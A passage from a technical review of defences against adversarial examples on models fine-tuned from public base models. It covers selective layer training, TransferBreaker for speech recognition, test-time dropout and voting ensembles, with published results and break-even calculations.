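| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Last-layer transfer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter complex ones. The claim about BitFit is well supported, since its area is 81.5% above the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. (They attach these percentages to the wrong datasets in their text.) The claim about Compacter has less support, since it rests on differences of 0.01 between Compacter and BitFit. Full fine-tuning, which freezes nothing, and last-layer transfer, which freezes all but the last layer, do poorly on most of the datasets, so neither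 looks like a good choice here.

All the areas are small, though. The models are not very robust to begin with, and the choice of method changes how fast they lose that robustness. A developer who wants real protection against an attacker with full access needs to include adversarial examples in training.

### Choosing layers by their contribution to robustness

Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model can greatly reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet base model on STL10 using three established forms of adversarial training, clean accuracy was 22.19%, 42.79% and 50.79%, compared with 62.81% for ordinary training. Their method, Gen-AF, reached 68.69% and had the highest accuracy under attack.

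In the first of Gen-AF's two stages, the developer trains the whole model on adversarial examples but uses a learning rate 50 times smaller for the base model's layers than for the new classifier. An extra term in the loss penalises any change the attack makes to how similar the images in a batch are to one another. This is meant to preserve the arrangement of classes that the base model has already learned.

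In the second stage, the developer measures how much each layer contributes to robustness. For layer i, with weights θᵢ, the contribution is

the maximum of L_adv(θ + Δ) − L_adv(θ) over changes Δ to layer i alone, with ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ‖θᵢ‖

L_adv is the loss on adversarial examples, and γ sets the size of the disturbance relative to the layer's own weights. If even the worst disturbance of that size hardly raises the loss, the model's robustness doesn't depend much on that layer. The developer picks the 20% of layers that contribute least to robustness, freezes the others, and trains the chosen ones on ordinary images to recover clean accuracy. Because the layers are chosen by measurement, the developer doesn't have to assume that the early ones matter most. When Zhou and colleagues trained more layers in this way, clean accuracy rose and robustness tended to fall.

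Gen-AF was tested on 20 small base models and six tasks. The table averages the results for the ten base models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy on images altered with AdvEncoder's pattern.

| New task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF | Accuracy under attack, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 80.0% | 91.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 85.5% | 74.0% |
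| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 57.3% | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| STL10 | 82.4% | 78.8% | 67.4% |
| House numbers | 93.0% | 86.4% | 76.6% |

Zhou and colleagues describe clean accuracy with and without Gen-AF as broadly similar, but with Gen-AF it fell by at least six points on two tasks and rose by 24 on another. Individual models varied even more. One built on the BYOL base model dropped from 83.23% to 60.62% on STL10. The large gains are unlikely to come from the defence, because adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary models were probably trained less thoroughly on those tasks, perhaps with most of their layers frozen. If so, the comparison understates how much Gen-AF reduces clean accuracy.

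On CIFAR-10, where ordinary training worked well, Gen-AF lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 7.6 points. If the attack always succeeded against the undefended model, Gen-AF would reduce total mistakes only when attackers altered more than about 9% of inputs. The true threshold must be higher, since no attack always succeeds.

It is also unclear how much the choice of layers contributes. In a test of the first stage alone, lowering the learning rate for the base model's layers from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised clean accuracy from 24.51% to 77.84% and accuracy under attack from 22.05% to 75.92%. This setting could explain most of Gen-AF's lead over the three established methods, unless the researchers tuned it for those as well. They mention matching only settings such as the budget and the number of passes.

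The main experiments don't include an attacker who applies Gen-AF to a copy of the base model and attacks the copy. This is a serious gap because, in the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues give, the developer generates the adversarial examples once, before training begins, and doesn't regenerate them as the weights change. That saves time (an epoch took about a third as long as with one established method), but the model learns to resist attacks on roughly the network it started from.

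### Training against attacks on the base model

Nafez and colleagues deliberately train the model only against attacks that someone with just the base model can make. Ordinary adversarial training uses a wider range of attacks, most of which require full access to the fine-tuned model. The researchers reasoned that leaving those out should help the model resist the remaining attacks better and lose less accuracy.

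They study speech recognition, and fine-tuned four large public models, two of them versions of OpenAI's Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic). They measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model inserts enough extra words. The attacker uses the base model to compute noise, without querying the fine-tuned one, and adds it to the speech at no more than about 1/500 of the speech's energy. The attack is untargeted, so any errors in the transcript count as success.

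This attack raised the word error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and language. More data hardly helped, as the error rate under attack stayed around 82% even with 1,000 hours of Polish speech.

The core of their defence, TransferBreaker, is to make adversarial examples on the fixed base model b and train the fine-tuned model f to transcribe them correctly:

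δ_base = the change within the budget that maximises the base model's loss, L_b(x + δ, y)

minimise the average of L_f(x + δ_base, y)

Let u(x) be the direction of change to the input x that most harms the base model. Under the same straight-line approximation as before, the new objective is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the slope of the fine-tuned model's loss along u(x). It therefore penalises sensitivity in one direction per input, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalises it in all directions.

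Nafez and colleagues compared training on base-model examples with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning in nine combinations. Training on base-model examples gave fewer errors in all nine, both on clean speech and under attack from the base model. For Whisper-Medium in Polish, the error rate under attack was 22.4% with base-model examples and 44.0% with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Doubling the length of the ordinary adversarial fine-tuning lowered its error rate only to 41.5%.

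### Keeping altered features close to the base model's

TransferBreaker adds a second term to the loss, which works on the features that the model's encoder produces:

(1/n) · ‖S(x + δ) − T(x)‖²

Here n is the number of features. The fine-tuned model computes S(x + δ) from altered speech, and the frozen base model computes T(x) from the original. Their difference combines the movement the attack causes in the fine-tuned model with the drift fine-tuning has caused on clean speech, so the term discourages both. Like Renofeation, this method protects a model while pulling it towards its base. A small drift on clean inputs does no harm if the model has also learned to ignore the attacker's changes.

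Adding this term to the rest of the method lowered the average error rate under attack from 31.4% to 28.4% over nine combinations of model and language, but most of the protection comes from the adversarial examples. In all four cases the researchers tested, replacing T(x) with the fine-tuned model's own features for the clean speech also helped, but less than using T(x).

### Attackers who copy the defence

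An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker would stop building attacks directly on the base model. Nafez and colleagues simulated an attacker who downloads the same base model, applies the whole published defence to it using different data (audiobook recordings), and builds the attack on this surrogate. Against models trained only on base-model examples, the surrogate attack was more than twice as damaging as the original attack built on the base model.

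To counter this, they add training examples made from a mixture of two gradients. At step j of an n-step attack, counting from 1, the direction of change is

(1 − j/2n) · (gradient of the base model's loss) + (j/2n) · (gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss)

after scaling both gradients to the same size. In a ten-step attack, the fine-tuned model's share grows from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The result should be an alteration that harms both models. The attacker's surrogate also starts from the base model, so a weakness that survives fine-tuning in the developer's model may well survive in the surrogate too. During training, a virtual coin toss decides whether each batch gets base-model examples or mixed ones. Using both every time lowered the error rate under attack by only 0.4 points in one test and nearly doubled the training time.

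The table gives average word error rates over three models and two languages, the cases in which Nafez and colleagues tested surrogates.

| Training | Clean speech | Attack from the base model | Attack from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model examples only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
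| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The mixed examples make the defense about one point worse against the simpler attacker but more than thirteen points better against the better-informed one. Against the better-informed attacker, TransferBreaker is only 1.9 points better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, and it takes 1.8 times as long to train. Its main advantages are on clean speech and against attackers who use the unmodified base model.

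Averaged over all twelve combinations, TransferBreaker had an error rate of 27.8% under attack from the base model and 18.9% on clean speech. The corresponding rates for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning were 42.8% and 20.3%. The 27.8% figure slightly understates TransferBreaker's vulnerability, because some other attacks produced error rates up to 3.6 points higher than the attack used here.

TransferBreaker adds 2.5 errors per hundred words of clean speech and removes 64.8 per hundred words of attacked speech, so it reduces total errors if attackers alter more than about 3.7% of recordings. This break-even share rises to about 5.8% when calculated with the surrogate attack for the defended model and the six cases in the table. That is still well below the 25.3% for neuron-distance retraining on faces, although word errors and misidentified people aren't really comparable. An error rate of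 43.1% would still make most transcripts useless.

The surrogate tests also show that keeping training data private provides some protection, but less than keeping the weights private. In four cases, Nafez and colleagues gave the attacker the developer's own training data, so that the surrogate differed from the target only in the random numbers used in training. The error rate was about 4.5 points higher than with the audiobook surrogate. Giving the attacker the target's actual weights raised it by another eight or nine points, to between 54.5% and 61.0%.

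Arakelyan and colleagues found the base model a better source of attacks than a fine-tuned copy, which seems to contradict these results, but their targets had no defence. TransferBreaker trains the model to resist attacks from the base model in particular. Those attacks then work badly, so a copy of the defended model becomes the better source.

### Robust models as a source of attacks

The surrogate in these tests was adversarially trained, which may have given it another advantage. *Defense That Attacks* found in December 2025 that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* had already found this for targeted attacks. The surrogate was also similar to its target, so the TransferBreaker tests can't separate the two effects.

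Attackers who obtain an adversarially trained model can use it to build more effective attacks on other models, although the training doesn't make the model itself easier to attack by this route. Publishing a robust base model may therefore protect developers who freeze its layers while helping attackers against everyone else's models. The developers who build on it can still be attacked, because an attacker has exact copies of their frozen layers and can search for remaining weaknesses. They should test their models with attacks built on the same robust base, since attacks built on an ordinary network will probably make the protection look better than it is.

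## Dropout at prediction time

The defences described so far all change the model's weights. A developer whose model is already in use might prefer to leave the weights alone and hide a random part of each input before the model processes it. This method applies dropout, which developers normally use only in training.

### Dropout in training and in prediction

During training, dropout sets each output of a layer to zero with some probability and draws a new random selection at every step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that this stops later layers from depending too heavily on any one neuron. Developers usually switch dropout off after training, so the finished model always gives the same answer to the same input.

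Some researchers keep dropout on at prediction time to estimate a model's uncertainty, which is probably low if the model gives the same answer under many random selections. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) uses this to look for adversarial examples. Its method runs each image through the network 50 times with dropout on and measures how much the outputs vary, because they vary differently for adversarial examples than for ordinary images.

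A developer can also add dropout to a trained network, which *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls injected dropout. Wang and colleagues tried a defence of this kind in 2018. They dropped pixels from the input image, using models that had not been trained on images with missing pixels.

### Dropping pixels

The defence blanks a fraction of the image's pixels, chosen at random, and classifies what is left. It does this three times with a new selection each time and returns the majority answer, or a random one if all three answers differ. Wang and colleagues found little improvement from more than three repetitions. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, though each prediction takes three times as much computing.

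| | Faces, no dropout | Faces, about 40% dropped | Irises, no dropout | Irises, 2% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.55% | 91.4% | 88.27% | 51.93% |
| Targeted success | 92.6% | 30.3% | 95.9% | 55.5% |
| Untargeted success | 100% | 92.47% | 100% | 100% |

On faces, the success rate of targeted attacks fell by two thirds, but the model still misclassified more than nine in ten of the images from untargeted attacks. Dropping more pixels didn't help, because the model then began to misclassify everything. Wang and colleagues report very similar results for traffic signs.

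The proposed explanation for the defence is that an attacker finds the smallest change that pushes an image over a class boundary, so a further random change may push it back. But feature matching should usually take an image well past the boundary, and the face results fit this. Dropping pixels restored the true label only 7.53% of the time, and it should have done so far more often if most of the images had been only just past the boundary.

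With the break-even formula, clean accuracy falls from 0.9855 to 0.914 and untargeted success from 1 to 0.9247, so

p = 0.0715 / (0.0715 + 0.9855 × 0.0753) = 0.0715 / 0.1457 ≈ 49.1%

When 49.1% of inputs are attacks, the undefended model is right on 0.509 × 0.9855 = 50.2% of all inputs. The defended model is right on the same percentage (0.509 × 0.914 + 0.491 × 0.9855 × 0.0753). The defence therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than about half of all inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls to about 8.8%.

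Neuron-distance retraining offers a better tradeoff than pixel dropout on faces. It reduced targeted success to almost the same level while lowering clean accuracy by less than half as much, and its break-even share was about half as high. Pixel dropout would be preferable mainly when the developer can't retrain the model.

The defence was useless on irises. Dropping one pixel in fifty caused a relative fall of 41% in clean accuracy and 42% in targeted success, so ordinary users lost about as much as attackers did. Untargeted success didn't fall at all, so the defence wouldn't be worth using against untargeted attacks, however common they were.

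### What three votes do

A made-up example shows how voting affects the two kinds of attack. Suppose that on a single pass an altered image has a 30% chance of getting the target label, a 10% chance of getting the true label, and a 60% chance of getting some other label. The target gets at least two of the three votes with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

and the true class with probability

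3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

A majority for the target is therefore uncommon, and a majority for the true class is rare.

The outcome the rest of the time depends on how the other 60% is divided. If it all belongs to one class, that class wins 64.8% of the time and the three votes all differ 10.8% of the time. If it is spread evenly over 63 classes, as it might be in a face model for 65 people, those classes together win 1.7% of the time and the votes all differ 73.9% of the time.

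In the second case, the random tie-break decides most answers. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they chose among the three votes or among all 65 classes. Choosing among the votes would make the target the answer 35.8% of the time overall and the true class 9.9%. Choosing among all the classes would lower those figures to 22.7% and 3.9%. Under either rule, at least 90% of the answers would be wrong.

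Voting over more passes wouldn't recover the true class. If the model made hundreds of passes and returned the most common label, the label with the highest chance on a single pass would almost always win. With the 60% spread over 63 classes, that label is the target, so voting over many passes would bring the targeted success rate for this image close to 100%. Voting makes the model return its most likely label more consistently, which helps on clean images because that label is usually correct, but hurts when it is wrong.

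*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a classifier averaging its outputs over all its random choices is no longer random, and that a fair test should attack that average. Attackers need enough samples to estimate the average well, because an altered image that fools the model on one pass may not fool the average.

### Attacks that allow for the missing pixels

An attacker who knows about the dropout can look for a change to the image that works whichever pixels are missing. The general method, expectation over transformation, optimises the image's average result over the random changes it may undergo. It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which applied it to objects meant to fool a classifier from many angles.

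For feature matching against pixel dropout, the problem could become

minimise the average over random masks m of ‖T(m ∘ x′) − T(xₜ)‖, subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

Here m is a grid of ones and zeros, and multiplying the image by it blanks the pixels where m is zero. The attacker can't compute the average over every possible mask but can estimate its gradient from a sample, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker draws perhaps ten masks, computes the gradient under each, and uses the average to update the image. Changes that help only when certain pixels are kept tend to cancel out, leaving changes that help under most masks.

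This needs no access to the fine-tuned model. The dropout happens before the frozen layers, so an attacker with the base model can simulate it exactly, except for which pixels are dropped, and needs to know the dropout rate only roughly. With ten masks per step, the 2018 attack would take about twenty minutes per pair of images instead of two minutes.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get round the defence by adding a dropout layer when crafting the image, but their results come from images made without one, so an informed attacker might do better than 30.3%. (A later section covers a 2019 re-test of pixel dropout.)

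Similar defences have done badly against informed attackers, although the attackers in these tests also had the model's weights. One defence drops random pixels and fills the gaps by smoothing the image. Its inventors tested it alongside other input transformations, the best of which kept accuracy above 60%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues bypassed every one of these transformations. Even against the strongest, they reduced accuracy to 0% and their targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

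Athalye and colleagues got the same result with a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. Its inventors had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible", and their own best attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over random choices, even when they counted an image as misclassified only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten.

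The method hasn't always worked as researchers have applied it. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that it beat every random or fixed transformation tested except cropping and rescaling, perhaps because cropping moves the pixels to new positions. But Athalye and colleagues defeated cropping and rescaling on a different network, so the failure may be due more to the attack's settings, which let each pixel change by at most 4/255, than to cropping. Pixel dropout leaves the surviving pixels where they were, so an attack should be able to account for it more easily.

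Wang and colleagues took the idea of randomising predictions from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which tested ten ways of spotting adversarial examples. They call it the most effective defence in that paper, but the paper also defeats it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the dropout detector caught 96% of examples from two older attacks and 75% from a stronger one that ignored the detector. It still caught 60% from an attack aimed directly at its score, because the score gave poor gradients. A revised attack, which looked for images that worked regardless of the random settings, succeeded 98% of the time, so a test that ended with the failed attack would have greatly overrated the defence.

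### Dropout inside the network

Dropout can also act on the features within the network. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version for networks that are already trained. It mostly removes small neuron outputs, whereas ordinary dropout treats all neurons alike and so often removes large outputs that the prediction depends on.

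For a layer with outputs hⱼ, it gives each neuron the probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|

and makes r random draws with these probabilities, putting each neuron back after it is drawn. It sets to zero every neuron that it never drew, and divides the outputs of the others by their chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so that the average output stays the same. With outputs of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the chances of surviving are 93.6%, 65.7% and 27.1%. If the largest output survives, it becomes 6.41.

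Dhillon and colleagues tested this on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with as many draws in each layer as the layer has neurons. An attack that could change each pixel by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 89.8% to 56.4%. Pruning raised accuracy under attack by 16.3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.5 points.

Those gains were measured against a single-step attack. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten random gradients at each, accuracy fell to 9% with perturbations of up to about 4/255 and to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

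Dhillon and colleagues also tried plain dropout and found that networks trained with it were about as robust as an ordinary network, whether or not dropout stayed on for prediction. They suspect that training with dropout teaches a network to give similar answers whichever neurons are missing, so dropping neurons at random has little effect.

An attacker who has only the base model can reproduce dropout on frozen layers but can't exactly reproduce dropout on retrained layers. Even on retrained layers, dropout would weaken feature matching only to the extent that it disturbs features that already resemble the target's.

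### Using the noise or tolerating it

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that attackers often don't need to average gradients over many random samples at each step. They repeated earlier attacks on several random defences with one sample per step, adjusting the step size or number of steps where necessary. The attacks still beat activation pruning and random resizing 100% of the time, and random cropping 99% of the time. The attack on random resizing took 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. Each step uses a new random sample, so taking many steps already does much of the averaging.

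Feature matching already takes 2,000 steps, so an attacker might defeat pixel dropout by drawing a single mask at each step, with almost no extra computation. Averaging gradients over several samples per step helps when the noise is heavy. Against strong random noise on the pixels, Gao and colleagues raised targeted success from 34.8% to 40.3% by taking fewer steps with ten samples each, using the same number of gradient computations. Dropping 40% of the pixels may well be heavy enough noise for averaging to help too.

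If a developer adds more noise and trains the model to give the same answers despite it, the noise won't change the model's answers to altered images either, so it won't protect the model.

An appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works through an example of this in which each input is a single number. Inputs from one class have a mean of −1 and those from the other have a mean of +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended model classifies each input by its sign, and the attacker can shift any input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column below is the product of the other two.

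| Model | Clean accuracy | Right answers that survive the attack | Right under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, model trained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a vote over many passes | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Adding noise seems to make the model more robust, and each step that recovers clean accuracy takes some of the gain away, until voting brings back the original model. But the last column never changes. The noisy model keeps a larger share of its right answers only because it had fewer to begin with, so in this example the defence costs accuracy and gains nothing. (The figures match exactly because of the chosen budget. With a smaller one, the undefended model would do better under attack than the noisy ones, and with a larger one it would do worse.)

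Gao and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They applied up to six random transformations to each input of a model that sorts photographs into ten classes. Training on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack then succeeded nearly every time. When they used strong pixel noise instead, targeted attacks almost never worked before training on noisy images and worked much more often afterward.

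Wang and colleagues wondered whether retraining the iris model to resist noise would make pixel dropout usable. Retraining might restore much of the clean accuracy, but the evidence above suggests it would also help altered images keep the attacker's label. To avoid this problem, Gao and colleagues suggest finding randomness that disrupts only adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded from the defences they broke that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it.

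### One prepared image or many attempts

The effect of random predictions on an attacker depends on how often the attacker can query the model. Someone who sends a single prepared image faces only one random selection of dropped pixels, so the attack's average success rate describes the risk well. A selection chosen at random once and kept secret would give this attacker the same average chance of success, so drawing new pixels for every prediction adds no protection against them.

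Drawing a new dropout mask for each prediction makes the model easier to attack for someone who can send the same image repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the model has a probability q of labelling an altered image correctly and each attempt is independent, the probability that it labels the image correctly N times in a row is qᴺ, which shrinks with every attempt unless q is 1. A model without randomness gives the same answer every time, so sending the image again doesn't help the attacker.

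For the face model, a targeted success rate of 30.3% per attempt could become as much as 1 − 0.697³ = 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten. These are upper limits, since some images may never succeed however often the attacker sends them. A login screen that locks after a few failures would limit the number of attempts, but a camera that keeps photographing someone at a door might not.

The developer can avoid the problem by using the same random selection for every prediction. Lucas and colleagues tested whether fixing the randomness in this way weakens three defences that add noise to the input, against an attacker with full access. It made almost no difference to two of them once the model combined a few noisy copies of the input. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to each image before cleaning it. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, and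 rose back to 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning, which is fair, but a loss of 21 points is still large. An attacker who has only the base model wouldn't know the fixed pattern, so they would probably gain less from it.

Randomness hinders an attacker who uses queries to search for an adversarial image, because each noisy answer is a less reliable guide to the next change. Gao and colleagues accept that this makes the search harder for an attacker with few queries, but add that the attacker may still be able to work out what the defence does to its inputs and average over the randomness offline. With pixel dropout and a public base model, the attacker can do this averaging from the start.

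DiffPure can also fail against a single prepared image. In the 2026 survey by Wang, Ge and colleagues, most of the untargeted images made by the OPS attack fooled it, although the attack made them using a different model and did not account for the noise.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that developers choose from a fairly small set of common ways to prepare inputs, so attackers can often guess the choice well enough for their attacks to transfer. It proposes a defence based on secrecy rather than randomness, which encrypts the bytes of each file with a secret key before the model processes them. An attacker without the key can't simulate the model's input, and resubmitting a file doesn't help because the result is always the same. This defence would be hard to combine with a public image model, though, because the frozen layers recognise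 edges and textures, which encryption would destroy. The developer would have to retrain those layers and would lose most of the benefit of starting from a base model.

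## Ensembles that vote

A vote over several runs of one randomised model mostly repeats that model's mistakes. In 2018, Wang and colleagues also proposed a vote among different models. The developer fine-tunes several models for the same task, each from a different public base model, and returns the answer most of them give. A feature-matching attack imitates features in one base model, so an image that fools one member of the ensemble may not fool the others.

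They proposed this defence without testing it, so they give no clean accuracy or attack success rate for a voting ensemble. They say it is unclear whether an attacker who knew about the vote could defeat it. They also describe training several models once as the only extra work, but every member has to process every input, so three similar-sized members triple the computing needed for each prediction.

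### How much a vote can help

Suppose an attack fools each of three members on 20% of images. If the failures are independent, the attack fools at least two members on

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

of images. If the members all fail on the same images, the attack still fools the majority 20% of the time. With five members, the figures are 5.8% for independent failures and again 20% for shared ones, so adding members helps only if they fail on different images.

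Voting can also make an ensemble fail more often than its individual members. If each of three members fails 20% of the time, and exactly one other fails whenever one does, the majority fails 30% of the time. Voting also raises the failure rate when members fail independently but more than half the time. An attack that fools each of the three members 80% of the time, as many untargeted attacks roughly do, fools the majority 89.6% of the time.

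A targeted attack wins the vote only if two members give the same chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack only has to make two members wrong, even if they give different labels, because the true label then has at most one vote. (If all three labels differ and the system picks one at random, it may still pick the right one.)

The transfer experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how large this difference could be. When adversarial examples were built on one network, other networks gave the attacker's target label for at most 4% of the targeted examples but misclassified at least 61% of the untargeted ones. If an ensemble has three such members and the attacker builds the image on one of them, the target label gets a majority only when at least one of the other two also chooses it, which happens at most 8% of the time. An untargeted attack that always fools the first member keeps the true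 label from getting a majority at least 61% of the time. An ensemble like the one Wang and colleagues proposed would therefore probably stop most targeted attacks built on a single member, but not most untargeted ones.

### Why the members need different base models

If the members share a base model and its frozen layers, each member gives the same output for the target image and for any image whose features exactly match the target's. When the match is imperfect, the members can differ only in how much mismatch they tolerate. With three members, the attack needs two votes, so it succeeds if the mismatch is below the second-largest tolerance. Members trained on the same data will probably have similar tolerances, so the vote adds little protection.

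Full fine-tuning lets the members become more different from each other, but possibly not different enough to stop an attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) fine-tuned ten ResNet-18 networks from one ImageNet model to classify CIFAR-10. Averaging their scores was more robust than using any single member, but accuracy still fell to about 0% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attacker had full access to all ten networks, so the shared base model may not be the main reason for the failure.

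Using different base models makes shared failures less likely, especially if the architectures differ. For their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues built untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. The table shows how often three of these attacks fooled two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2) and two vision transformers (ViT and PiT). The last two columns show how often a vote of three would lack a majority for the true label, calculated with ResNet-50 as the third member and assuming that the models fail independently.

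| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT | PiT | Vote with both convolutional networks | Vote with both transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 33.6% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 53.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 80.3% | 33.7% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 83.5% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 96.8% | 78.3% |

I-FGSM is a basic gradient attack, MI-FGSM won a 2017 contest, and GRA is a later method. Transformers make much better partners for the ResNet than other convolutional networks do, but every ensemble in the table fails more often than either of the ResNet's partners would alone, because the attacker already controls one of the three votes and needs only one more. A developer who suspects that attackers know one of the base models may do better to leave that model out of the ensemble.

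These attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and the networks were doing their original task, so the rates could be quite different for fine-tuned models attacked with smaller pixel changes.

Using several base models can also lower clean accuracy. With last-layer transfer on the 102 kinds of flower, the 2018 experiments reached 82.25% from VGG16 but only 43.63% from ResNet50. If one member is right 98% of the time and two others 70%, with independent mistakes, a majority is right only 90.2% of the time, because the weaker members sometimes outvote the best one. Face recognition could well have this problem if the developer can find only one good base model trained on faces.

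Combining members that are about equally accurate usually raises clean accuracy, which few other defences do. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with error rates of 8.30% to 8.67%. Averaging their predictions lowered the error rate to 6.78%.

### Attacking every member at once

An attacker who knows about the vote can look for one image that fools several members. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up the feature distances over all the base models:

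minimise Σᵢ ‖Tᵢ(x′) − Tᵢ(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

Here Tᵢ is the features at the last frozen layer of base model i. The attacker would probably need to weight the terms, since features in one network may be numerically much larger than in another. Each step now needs a gradient from every base model, so with three of them an attack that took two minutes would take about six. The attacker still doesn't need any of the fine-tuned models. Two out of three votes are enough, so the attacker can also leave out the member whose features are hardest to match.

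The attacker now has to fool several networks with the same small change to the image. A linear approximation gives a rough estimate of how much larger that change must be. Suppose the directions that most increase the losses of M members are at right angles to one another. A change midway between them raises each loss only 1/√M as fast as a change of the same length aimed at that member alone. Raising the losses of all three members by as much as an attack on one would therefore takes a change √3, or about 1.73, times as large, and doing so for two members takes one about 1.41 times as large. The required change is smaller if the members share weaknesses and larger if their directions partly oppose each other.

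He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested joint attacks with full access to the models. One defence combined a general classifier of handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each of which knew only some of the digits. The joint attack was

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

where J measures how far member Fⱼ is from giving the target label t, the sum covers every member that can give that label, and c is a constant. This attack looks for the smallest change that works, without a fixed budget. It succeeded on every image they tried, and every member that knew the target digit voted for it. The average change was 81.2% larger than for a single classifier.

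Each digit can receive votes from 11 of the 21 classifiers. If their weaknesses had been unrelated, the straight-line estimate is that fooling the ensemble would take about 3.3 times the change needed to fool one classifier. The actual figure was 1.8 times, so the specialists evidently shared many weaknesses, even though they were trained on different sets of digits.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial examples and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors required a change to the image 60% larger than the one needed to fool the undefended network. Examples built against one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair, which helps explain why combining them added so little.

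He et al. conclude that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one, because the changes needed were still small. That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker can use a larger change. But if the attacker's changes are already as large as they can be without people noticing, needing 60% or 80% more could make many attacks fail. These tests don't show how often a joint feature-matching attack would succeed within the 2018 budget, because they measured the size of the change needed, not the success rate at a fixed limit.

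Tramèr and colleagues tested EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and outputs with different numerical precision. Their attack ignored the voting and ran 100 gradient steps on the average of the three networks' probabilities. It cut accuracy to 1.5% with changes of up to about 8/255 per pixel. The EMPIR paper had reported 13.5% accuracy when the maximum change was about three times as large.

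*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful about weak defences. It trains each member of an ensemble on images transformed in a different way, and applies the same transformation to new inputs before that member classifies them. The paper argues that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every kind of attack, but that many different ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. This is plausible for attacks that ignore the ensemble, but it doesn't follow that the members would resist a single image designed to fool them despite all their transformations. Each added member also increases the computation needed for every prediction.

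### Training the members to differ

Developers can also train the members together so that they share fewer weaknesses. Pang and colleagues did this with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains the members to score the wrong classes differently while still predicting the right one.

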